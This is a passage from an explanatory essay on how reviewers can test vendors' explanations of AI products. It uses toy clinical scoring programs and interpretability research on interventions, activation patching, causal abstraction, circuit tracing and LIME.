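Explanatory faithfulness assumes that the network has a method for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, because a network that does well on data it was not trained on must have picked up some regularity, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can replace a list of a pendulum's positions. They also cite InceptionV1, which was trained only to label images but formed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and used them to detect cars. They conclude that the network already contains an explanation, which they call the "ur-explanation", and that researchers can extract it.

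They support this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They apply it first to networks, whose successful predictions suggest that they have captured some real structure. They then apply it to explanations of networks, arguing that an explanation that correctly predicts a network's internal values at layer after layer could be wrong only by a remarkable coincidence.

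The first application needs care, because Program A predicts well in the clinic only thanks to where the clinic uses its portable scanner. Its success is no miracle, and we learn nothing about lungs from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. The second application is more persuasive, but researchers can still be misled. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes two groups that gave apparently valid but incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same model. At least one group was wrong, although both could inspect every number in the model.

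Even a correct account might be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a network relies on it and no explanation could convey it to people. Their whole project depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, an assumption they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The weak form of the principle is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of these networks, and the strong form is that they can understand all of it. An understandable explanation should be fairly short, so they expect its length to grow more slowly than the number of weights and not to depend on the number of possible inputs.

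They offer no argument that the principle is true and invite others to prove or refute it. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a particular product has a readable account until somebody produces one.

### The shortest account within a set error

Gauderis and colleagues propose a way to compare candidate accounts. Imagine that one person has to convey a model's behaviour to another. She can send an explanation, followed by corrections wherever the explanation is wrong. The length of the whole message, in bits, is

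description length = complexity of the explanation + cost of correcting it

"Program A raises an alert exactly when the scan is portable" needs no corrections. "Program A raises an alert exactly when oxygen is low" is about as short, but it needs two corrections to cover all four combinations of scanner type and oxygen level. It needs none if only the clinic's past patients count. Somebody therefore has to decide which inputs to include before anyone can work out how many corrections an explanation needs.

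Statisticians who fit models to noisy data often minimise the sum of a model's complexity and its error, which lets a simpler model make up for a worse fit. Gauderis and colleagues instead set a maximum error and then look for the simplest explanation within it, because what they are explaining is fully known and contains no noise. An explanation that exceeds the limit is rejected, however simple it is. The user also chooses how to measure the error. The measure can cover only inputs that occur naturally, or also what happens under interventions, which is the concern of causal abstraction.

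Describing a model in more parts can make the description shorter, even though the connections between the parts must be described too. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies two animals and two colours. They count 16 bits for each part or connection and 8 bits for each weight.

| Description of the classifier | Parts and connections | Weights | Total |
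|---|---|---|---|
| One block from inputs to outputs | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour outputs, both fed by a shared block | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, with the shared block feeding only the animal output | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

The last step removes a connection that the colour output did not need. It saves 80 bits, and a reader can now study how the classifier identifies colours without thinking about animals.

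The assigned bit counts are arbitrary, and a short description need not be a clear one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file into a zip archive does not obviously make it easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for relating each part to concepts that people already have. A shorter description is a better explanation only if the bits it saves outweigh any increase in this penalty, which varies from reader to reader and is hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues leave automating the search to future work.

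Failing to find a simpler explanation of the model within the permitted error is evidence that none exists, but not proof. The length of the shortest program that computes a given function is uncomputable in general, as Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, so no procedure can always confirm that an account is the shortest.

### Whether a faithful explanation must equal the program

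Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining opaque models at all. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. By an explanation she means a second model that imitates the first. She argues that if it were completely faithful to the original, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the original is therefore wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation or the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives a version of the argument in which the explanation makes the same predictions as the original.

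Program A shows that an explanation can be completely faithful to a program without being equal to it. When the program runs, the processor copies S into a register (a small store inside the chip), copies 0.5 into another and multiplies them, among other steps. The formula 0.1 + 0.5·S + 0.2·O leaves out these steps, but everything it states is correct. It would still be correct if the vendor translated the code for a chip with different registers.

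Philosophers sometimes distinguish abstraction, which leaves things out, from idealisation, which puts something false in. Fleisher (2022) mentions this distinction in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. By Rudin's argument, an omission counts as an error.

Rudin's point about redundancy is stronger. If the clinic wanted the same alerts, it could uninstall program A and ask which scanner the staff had used. More generally, she recommends using models simple enough to serve as their own explanations. She thinks they are often about as accurate as more complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. But while program A is running, a reviewer has to judge it, and the rule about the scanner is a true account of its alerts. An explanation of a single run also couldn't replace the program. It may be true that the scanner made the difference for one man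 of 60, but nobody could use that fact to produce the next patient's score.

Her conclusion does hold when a program has no shorter exact account. Rao proves this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. An explanation that gives the right output for every input is itself a program for the function, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest one. Any shorter explanation must therefore be wrong for at least one input.

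But the limit depends on the function, and a vendor's code can be far longer than the shortest program that does the same thing, as Program A's machine instructions are. At the other extreme, a program might look up each of a million patients in a table that someone filled in by tossing a coin. Almost certainly no rule much shorter than the table would reproduce the table's entries, so any short account will be wrong about many patients.

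It is hard to know where a large network falls between these extremes. For functions whose outputs change at a limited rate, Rao finds that the length of explanation needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao also shows that an explanation of the model's behaviour near one case can be much simpler than one of the whole model. A vendor might therefore be able to explain one patient's alert briefly and exactly, but not the whole product. The theorem covers only outputs, and an account that also has to match the intermediate steps must be at least as long.

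### When false models help

Other philosophers accept that explanations of opaque models will be false in places but deny that this makes them useless. Fleisher divides the objection into three claims: explanation models compute a different function from the original model, they sometimes give different answers, and a model with both faults probably provides little understanding. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, because scientists gain a great deal of understanding from models with both faults.

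His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law assumes that molecules do not interact. They do, and physicists have a more accurate equation that accounts for this. But the simpler law is close enough within a well-understood range of conditions, and its success there indicates that the interactions hardly matter in that range. Biologists likewise explain why vampire bats feed hungry companions with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are plainly false of bats, but they help to isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

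Program A has an idealised model too:

score = 0.2 + 0.5·S

This treats oxygen as if it had no effect, so its score is always off by 0.1. It gives 0.7 where program A gives 0.8 or 0.6, and 0.2 where program A gives 0.1 or 0.3. Yet it produces the right alert every time and directs attention to the scanner.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that true explanations in the traditional sense are impossible for many opaque models, so people should aim for understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but to be useful it must have the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez considers a counterexample from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who says that a man who believes vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, clearly does not understand why it burned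 down. Páez replies that an engineer may use Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge, and although the theory is strictly false, it would be odd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

Both judgements seem right, and they are compatible. The errors in Newtonian mechanics are far too small to matter for a bridge, so the engineer can still use it to find the part that gave way, while the man with the burned house has the wrong cause.

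Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth, but also wants to separate helpful idealisations from deceptive ones. *SIDEs* gives the example of a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The simplification had to be removed because people wanted to know who was responsible for the pollution, and the model attributed too much of it to farms. Similarly, 0.2 + 0.5·S is harmless to someone who asks why program A raised an alert, but it would mislead someone who asks why the score was 0.8 rather than 0.6.

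Fleisher concedes that current methods of explaining opaque models often disagree with one another and may rarely succeed. He thinks the rest of science is in much the same position, since we know about bat evolution and subatomic particles only through models. A reviewer with access to a program is better placed, because they can trace the run and change values inside it. The usefulness of an explanatory model is therefore a poor reason not to check it, even if an approximate account might be enough for some clinical purposes. Fleisher himself requires an explanation to be true when an organisation owes somebody its reasons. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, low income must have driven the decision.

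### What "exact" should mean

Páez requires simplified models to be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". Stating a model's error warns the user and also turns a useful but false statement into a true one that a reviewer can check. For example, "the score is 0.2 + 0.5·S" is false of program A, but adding "to within 0.1" makes it true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add that somebody must also choose how to measure precision. Both choices depend on the purpose, since a guarantee about a safety-critical product needs a finer account than routine monitoring does. An exact explanation, then, is one that is true at a stated level, over stated inputs and within a stated error. Each of these accounts of program A qualifies:

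| Account | What it describes | Inputs | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert appears exactly when the scan is portable | Alerts | All four combinations | None |
| The program adds 0.1, 0.5·S and 0.2·O and raises an alert at 0.5 or more | Steps, scores and alerts | All four combinations | Rounding in the last digits |
| The score is 0.2 + 0.5·S | Scores | All four combinations | 0.1 |
| An alert appears exactly when oxygen is low | Alerts | The clinic's past records | None |

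A change to the product can reduce the range of cases in which an account is true. Once the vendor adds the rule for patients over 80, the first two accounts hold only for patients aged 80 or under. If the product contains a language model, even an exact account of the network alone leaves out the prompts, tools and sampling around it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that such an account may explain little about how the whole system behaves.

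The last row of the table does not justify the vendor's sentence "the alert is due to low oxygen", even for past patients, because the row only describes which patients had alerts and "due to" is a claim about how the program reached those alerts.

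## Testing whether the account is the procedure the program used

Saying that low oxygen caused an alert implies that the alert would not have appeared if oxygen had been normal. The philosopher James Woodward based his theory of causal explanation, interventionism, on implications like this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises the idea: explaining a result means identifying what made a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation of a program's output therefore implies predictions that a reviewer can check by changing something and running the program again.

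Such a change is called an intervention. The reviewer sets one input or internal value, lets the program recompute whatever depends on it, and holds everything else fixed.

### Changing the inputs

If the vendor's sentence is correct, the alert for the patient with a portable scan and low oxygen (S = 1 and O = 1) will disappear when the reviewer sets O to 0 and leaves S at 1. Program B gives 0.3 and no alert, as predicted, but program A gives 0.6 and still raises the alert. Setting S to 0 instead gives 0.3 in A and 0.6 in B.

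This intervention changes the number the program receives, not the patient. Giving the patient oxygen would be a different experiment. It might raise saturation above 92% and also leave the patient well enough to walk to the fixed scanner. Both inputs would then change, the alert would disappear under either program, and staff might attribute this to the oxygen.

Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the version of program A with the rule for patients over 80 raises an alert for a woman of 85 who had a portable scan. If the reviewer sets S to 0, the age rule still raises the alert. If the reviewer instead sets her age to 60, the scanner still raises it. The alert goes away only when both change together, so a reviewer who changed them only one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, when either was enough.

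### Changing values inside the run

Now suppose a third vendor sells program C, which has no weights. It looks the score up in a table.

```
1  row = 2·S + O
2  score = entry number "row" in the list 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 (counting from 0)
3  alert = yes if score is at least 0.5, otherwise no
```

Program C gives the same score as program A for all four combinations of inputs, so changing the inputs cannot distinguish them. This doesn't matter for an explanation such as "the scanner made the difference between an alert and no alert", which is true of both. But "the program adds 0.5 for a portable scan" describes a step that only A performs. An engineer who believed it of program C would look for a weight to adjust and find none. To lower C's scores for portable scans, the engineer would have to edit two entries in its list, and could easily forget one.

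To test a claim about steps, a reviewer has to change a value inside the run. A common way to do this is an interchange intervention, which neural network researchers also call activation patching. The reviewer runs the program on two inputs, called the base and the source. Then they repeat the base run, but at one point overwrite an internal value with the value it had in the source run.

The base run uses a patient with S = 1 and O = 1, and the source run uses a patient with S = 0 and O = 0. In program A, the scanner term is 0.5 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Copying the 0 into the base run gives a score of 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. In program B, the same operation gives 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6. Program C has no scanner term, and the only value it computes before the score is the row number. Copying the source run's row number, 0, into the base run gives a score of 0.1.

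| Change to the run with S = 1 and O = 1 | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, alert | 0.8, alert | 0.8, alert |
| Set O to 0 | 0.6, alert | 0.3, no alert | 0.6, alert |
| Set S to 0 | 0.3, no alert | 0.6, alert | 0.3, no alert |
| Copy the scanner term (in C, the row number) from a run with S = 0 and O = 0 | 0.3, no alert | 0.6, alert | 0.1, no alert |

The last row separates all three programs, and it uses only the two kinds of patient that the clinic already has.

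### Causal abstraction and its accuracy score

Causal abstraction is the general form of this test. It compares a detailed system L, such as a program with all its internal values, with a simpler account H. Both consist of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones, and Run(L) stands for all the values that L ends up with. The person proposing the account has to supply two translations. One, written τ, turns states of L into values of the variables in H. The other, written ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in an agreed set,

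τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

To compute the left side, we intervene on the program, let it finish, and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the account, and let the account finish. Both sides must give the same values.

For example, let L be the machine instructions of program A and H its formula. Intervention i writes 0 to the register that holds the scanner term, and ω(i) sets 0.5·S to 0 in the formula. The processor's final bit pattern translates under τ to a score of 0.3, and the formula also gives 0.3, so the formula correctly predicts the effect of changing a register that does not appear in it.

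In constructive causal abstraction, the simplest kind, each variable in the account corresponds to a group of variables in the program. The groups do not overlap, and some of the program's variables may belong to no group.

Accounts of neural networks rarely fit perfectly, so researchers try many interchange interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the fraction of interventions where the network's output matches the account's prediction. Suppose someone claims that program C follows program A's formula and that its row number is the scanner term. With four possible inputs as the base and four as the source, there are 16 interventions. The scores match in the 8 cases where both patients have the same value of O, so the accuracy is 50%. If the researcher compares only alerts, all 16 match and the accuracy is 100%, because in both programs the alert follows the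 source patient's scanner. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which output the researcher compared.

### Finding the steps in a network

In a neural network, someone first has to find the value to copy. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, which they are if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious method is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two answers.

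They describe a small hand-built network that does this. It receives the four objects as numbers x₁ to x₄, and its first two internal units compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 if the first two objects are the same, while one is positive and the other is 0 if they differ. Together, the units therefore show whether the first pair matches, which is the first check. We can copy their values from a run in which the first pair differs into a run in which both pairs match. If the account is correct, the output should switch from "same" to "different", and it does.

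Training seldom produces a network organised this neatly. When researchers including Geiger trained a network on this task, they could not find separate groups of units for the separate checks. They did find the checks after rotating the space of a layer's activity, which means describing the layer by weighted sums of its units instead of by the units themselves. A method called distributed alignment search gradually adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions give the outputs that the account predicts. The researchers then measure the accuracy on held-out cases. Even so, because the method looks for a mapping that makes the account succeed, how strongly success supports the account depends on how freely the method can search.

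### Texas and California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind on a commercial language model. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

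The researchers drew a graph of the features active during the run and how they influenced each other. They grouped related features and labelled the groups "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph suggested that "Dallas" activated "Texas", which then combined with "capital" to produce the answer. It also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

They then intervened on the model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. They also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered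 "Sacramento".

If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no reason to expect this swap to produce the capital of California. The swap produced the specific new answer that the account had predicted. That is stronger evidence than seeing the answer get worse when a step is suppressed, since damage to many parts of a network can do that. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not relabel them to suit the results.

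The experiment does not show how often the model reasons this way. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as success cases and say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some swaps to places other than US states also needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

### The features belong to a substitute

The "Texas" features are parts of a second network, not of Claude itself. Individual neurons in language models usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained this network to imitate Claude with parts that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It takes the model's activity at each layer as input and is trained to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. Its units are the features. A penalty during training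 keeps most of them inactive at any moment, and people label them by looking at texts that activate them. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

For a smaller 18-layer model, the largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add terms that correct the substitute's errors. They also freeze the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The corrections guarantee that the substitute matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two networks work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond to perturbations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) likewise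 holds that a perturbation should have the same effect on the substitute as on the original.

A substitute can fail this standard even when its outputs are nearly perfect. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes a network that finds the absolute value of each number in a list separately, by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x). When one particular list made up 5% of the training data, the substitute developed a feature that recognised the whole list and produced its memorised answer, which the original network would have calculated number by number. In this example, Olah could remove the false feature by also training the substitute to respond as the original does to small changes in the input, though he presents the work as preliminary.

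*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a different failure, in a small network whose true method the researchers knew. The substitute replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same results. This fault makes it harder to tell whether a model reasoned or just looked something up. It casts less doubt on the Texas result, because a substitute with this fault would tend to omit an intermediate step rather than add a false one.

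Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Texas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, with the caveat that its features come from the substitute. The answer "Sacramento" came from Claude, however, and if the substitute had badly misrepresented Claude's calculation, its predictions would tend to fail when the researchers tested them on Claude. Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the doubt about the substitute but doesn't remove it.

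Lindsey and colleagues' technique holds activity before a chosen layer at set values, so some of the internal effects they observed were bound to agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. A reviewer who sees a diagram of features influencing one another should ask which arrows researchers confirmed in the original model.

### Choosing the right comparison

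Researchers can avoid the substitute by changing the model's own neurons, but the results can still mislead. The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examines how much such demonstrations establish, using different, smaller models.

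Yavuz gave a model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons with a large effect for each question. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But the selected neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was, and giving them their values from other capital questions hardly changed the answers. This suggests that they did not hold the model's knowledge of the capital in question.

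Setting program A's starting value of 0.1 to zero lowers every patient's score, but copying the value from one patient's run to another's changes nothing, because it is always 0.1. The score therefore depends on a value that carries no information about any patient. An interchange intervention can reveal this, but a comparison with random neurons can't.

In a second study, Yavuz tested three small models on two-step questions. One question leads from the Eiffel Tower to France, and then from France to Paris. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they had when the model answered the first step alone. One model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". The answer began with the intermediate step in 9 of 11 questions for two of the models and in 8 of 10 for the third. Changing random neurons never had this effect. But part of the effect was general disruption, because values from an unrelated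 question also weakened the model's preference for the right answer.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. A few neurons were often enough to shift the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one. In some of the chains where the full group did this, two subsets that shared no neurons could each do it alone. This was true of 3 of 10 chains for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Someone who had found only one of these subsets could have presented it as the mechanism and supported the claim with a successful intervention.

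### Rival accounts that pass the same tests

A wrong account of program A can pass too. Suppose the vendor supplies A only as machine code, and a consultant claims that it runs program B's formula. The consultant has records of the clinic's two kinds of patient. A holds two internal values, which are 0.5 and 0.2 for the ill patients and both 0 for the others. Program B's formula has a scanner term of 0.2 and an oxygen term of 0.5, so the consultant labels A's 0.2 "scanner" and its 0.5 "oxygen", which is the wrong way round.

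The consultant runs interchange interventions with an ill patient as the base and a healthy one as the source. Copying the value labelled "scanner" gives 0.6 and copying the one labelled "oxygen" gives 0.3, both as B's formula predicts. Copying both gives 0.1. The false account scores 100% and matches the intermediate values as well as the outputs. It fails for a patient with a portable scan and normal oxygen, where it predicts 0.3 but the program gives 0.6.

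Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if the tests leave only one candidate. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wanted to know which simpler logical operations the network used to compute XOR, and where in the network it performed them.

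The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logical operations consistent with their activity. There were 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate methods for computing XOR and looked for places in the network where the steps might be. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each method.

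Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of competing accounts from 38 to 910,000 by the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of accounts, up to about four operations, but did not bring it down to one. Choosing the simplest account did not leave only one either.

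These numbers overstate the problem for most reviewers. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible whether they describe different methods or place the same method in different units. A clinician who asks why an alert appeared does not care which units did the adding. The networks are also tiny, and the researchers leave open whether the problem is as bad in large models, though they did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Even with these limitations, two different methods both passed with perfect scores in one network.

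### A proof that unrestricted mappings prove nothing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any mapping, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem requires five assumptions and covers interchange interventions and combinations of them.

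| Assumption | Why Sutter and colleagues accept it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | Texts are finite strings, and images consist of pixels with a limited set of values |
| Two different inputs never leave a layer in the same state | This almost certainly holds for untrained language models if arithmetic is exact, and seems close to true in practice |
| At every layer, some state would lead to each possible output | It can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token |
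| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Modern networks are large |
| The network performs the task correctly | People rarely try to explain a network that doesn't |

Roughly, the proof works because each layer's state still identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from that state, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and select a state that makes the network produce that output. The mapping then carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only converts the selected state into the output.

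Program C gives a mild example. Its row number for the ill patient is 3, which is 11 in binary. The row number can be split into binary digits, with the first representing "scanner" and the second "oxygen". Copying the first digit from a healthy patient's run changes 11 to 01, which is row 1, and the score is 0.3, as program A's formula predicts. With this mapping, the formula passes every interchange intervention on program C, although C never adds anything. The earlier test separated the programs only because it treated the row number as a single value.

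Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible mappings on language models from the Pythia family, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses accordingly. With a flexible mapping, it reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this case, because untrained models violate its last assumption.

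Mappings restricted to rotations and similar linear operations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. A high score therefore gave some information about the network when the mapping was linear, but almost none when it was flexible. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because some networks may store information in ways that linear mappings miss. Researchers who use only linear mappings could overlook the true method, but without that restriction they can confirm any method.

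### What survives of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a procedure. They argue that even a strange mapping gives the researcher control over the network, because it specifies exactly how to manipulate the network to make it behave as the algorithm would. They find it hard to see what more a causal explanation should provide for a single fixed set of inputs and outputs.

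People rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen from a system. They also want to know what it will do next. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child checks each pair and then compares the answers, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down, so failure with arrows would count against that account. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an account can be true in their minimal sense and still explain little. To predict new cases, its mapping has to follow the way the system handles information. They cite evidence that steps found with linear mappings help to predict how models will do on unfamiliar versions of a task.

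So the two papers differ mainly in wording. Sutter and colleagues say that causal abstraction is not enough, and Geiger and colleagues say that it is enough for a procedure to be present but not for a good explanation. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data, or that it would work on inputs outside that data. A reviewer can conclude from both papers that high accuracy on the cases used to find a mapping shows very little, and that high accuracy on new cases with a simple mapping is considerably stronger evidence.

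A narrower question is whether two networks use the same method, which Sun and Toneva (2026) try to answer in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* without identifying the method. They count two accounts as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other, so they don't have to choose a single account for each network. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then test whether a network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to the other network's. If it is equally similar to both, the two networks probably share a method.

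Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-built methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each method. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of networks were scored from 0 to 1, and pairs that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01. On a sentence task like the one with Juana and Kristi, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this task. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

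A regulator might use such a comparison after a software update to judge whether evidence about the old version's method still applies. The comparison would not show whether the original account was right, and it relies on linear comparisons, so Sutter and colleagues' dilemma applies to it too.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A vendor who claims to know how a product reaches its results should put predictions in writing before testing. Each prediction should name the run, the value to change and the expected output. For program B, one might read: "For a patient with S = 1 and O = 1, setting O to 0 lowers the score to 0.3 and removes the alert." One rerun can refute it. Yavuz wrote down definitions and decision rules before each step and listed every later change. Yavuz found that rival groups of neurons are more common when a model is unsure of its answer. This finding depends on a cut-off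 chosen after seeing some of the results, and Yavuz labels it exploratory. Vendors should label such findings the same way, and report how many cases they tried as well as how many worked.

The tests should include inputs that weren't used to find the account and that break the patterns in the old data. For the chest clinic, that means a record with a portable scan and normal oxygen, made up if necessary. With language models, rewording a question is a weak test. The effects Yavuz found carried over to rewordings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions.

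If the account refers to values inside a neural network, the vendor should state which kinds of mapping the researchers allowed and why. It is also useful to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the account scores nearly as well there, the score reflects the mapping rather than anything the product learned. The vendor should also compare the chosen units' values with the values those same units take on other inputs, since a comparison with random units would not have exposed the constant neurons in Yavuz's first study.

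The tests in the file will leave some assumptions unchecked. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state these assumptions, and lists several for activation patching: that the parts under study carry all the influence on the result, that the intervention does not activate routes that are dormant in normal use, and that the measured output reflects the property the claim is about. The 16 interventions on program C show why the last assumption matters, since the same false account got 50% when tested on scores and 100% when tested on alerts.

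Many reviewers will have no access to a product's internal values. They can still change its inputs, but they should treat the vendor's claims about the steps between input and output as untested.

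## Judging feature scores, heatmaps and simplified models

Vendors often supply a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the program has given its result. It may be a list of inputs with a number for each, or a heatmap laid over an image. This is usually better evidence than a sentence the vendor wrote, because the method has to run the program or read its internal values. But each method provides only narrow information about the program, and often not what a clinician wants to know.

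### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs one case and a way to run the program. It describes the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many variants with random parts switched off, runs the program on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Variants closer to the original count for more, and a limit on the number of parts keeps the sum short. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

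L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the program, π measures how close a variant is to the original, L is the squared error weighted by π, and Ω penalises complexity. The explanation consists of the weights in g.

For the patient with S = 1 and O = 1, program A returns 0.3 when the scanner is switched off, 0.6 when the oxygen is switched off and 0.1 when both are. A sum with weights of 0.5 for the scanner and 0.2 for oxygen fits every result. For program B, the two weights are swapped. LIME can distinguish the programs because it generates the patients missing from the clinic's records.

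The weights belong to LIME's model, though, and may not be in the program. LIME also gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 for Program C, which looks its scores up in a table. LIME's result therefore supports claims about how the output responds to changes near this case, but not about the steps the program takes to produce it.

The fit can also be poor. With the age rule added to program A, either age or scanner was enough to raise an alert for the woman of 85, and no weighted sum can express that. If all the variants count equally, the best fit gives each fact 0.5 and starts from 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 alerts for a patient who had one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a program may be too irregular for a linear explanation to be faithful even close to the case, and they propose measuring the error on the variants and showing it to the user. A vendor who uses LIME should report that error.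 *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of variants adds uncertainty to the weights, so the vendor should also run LIME several times.

LIME is good at exposing some faults that an accuracy figure does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of posts not used in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

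### SHAP: sharing out the score

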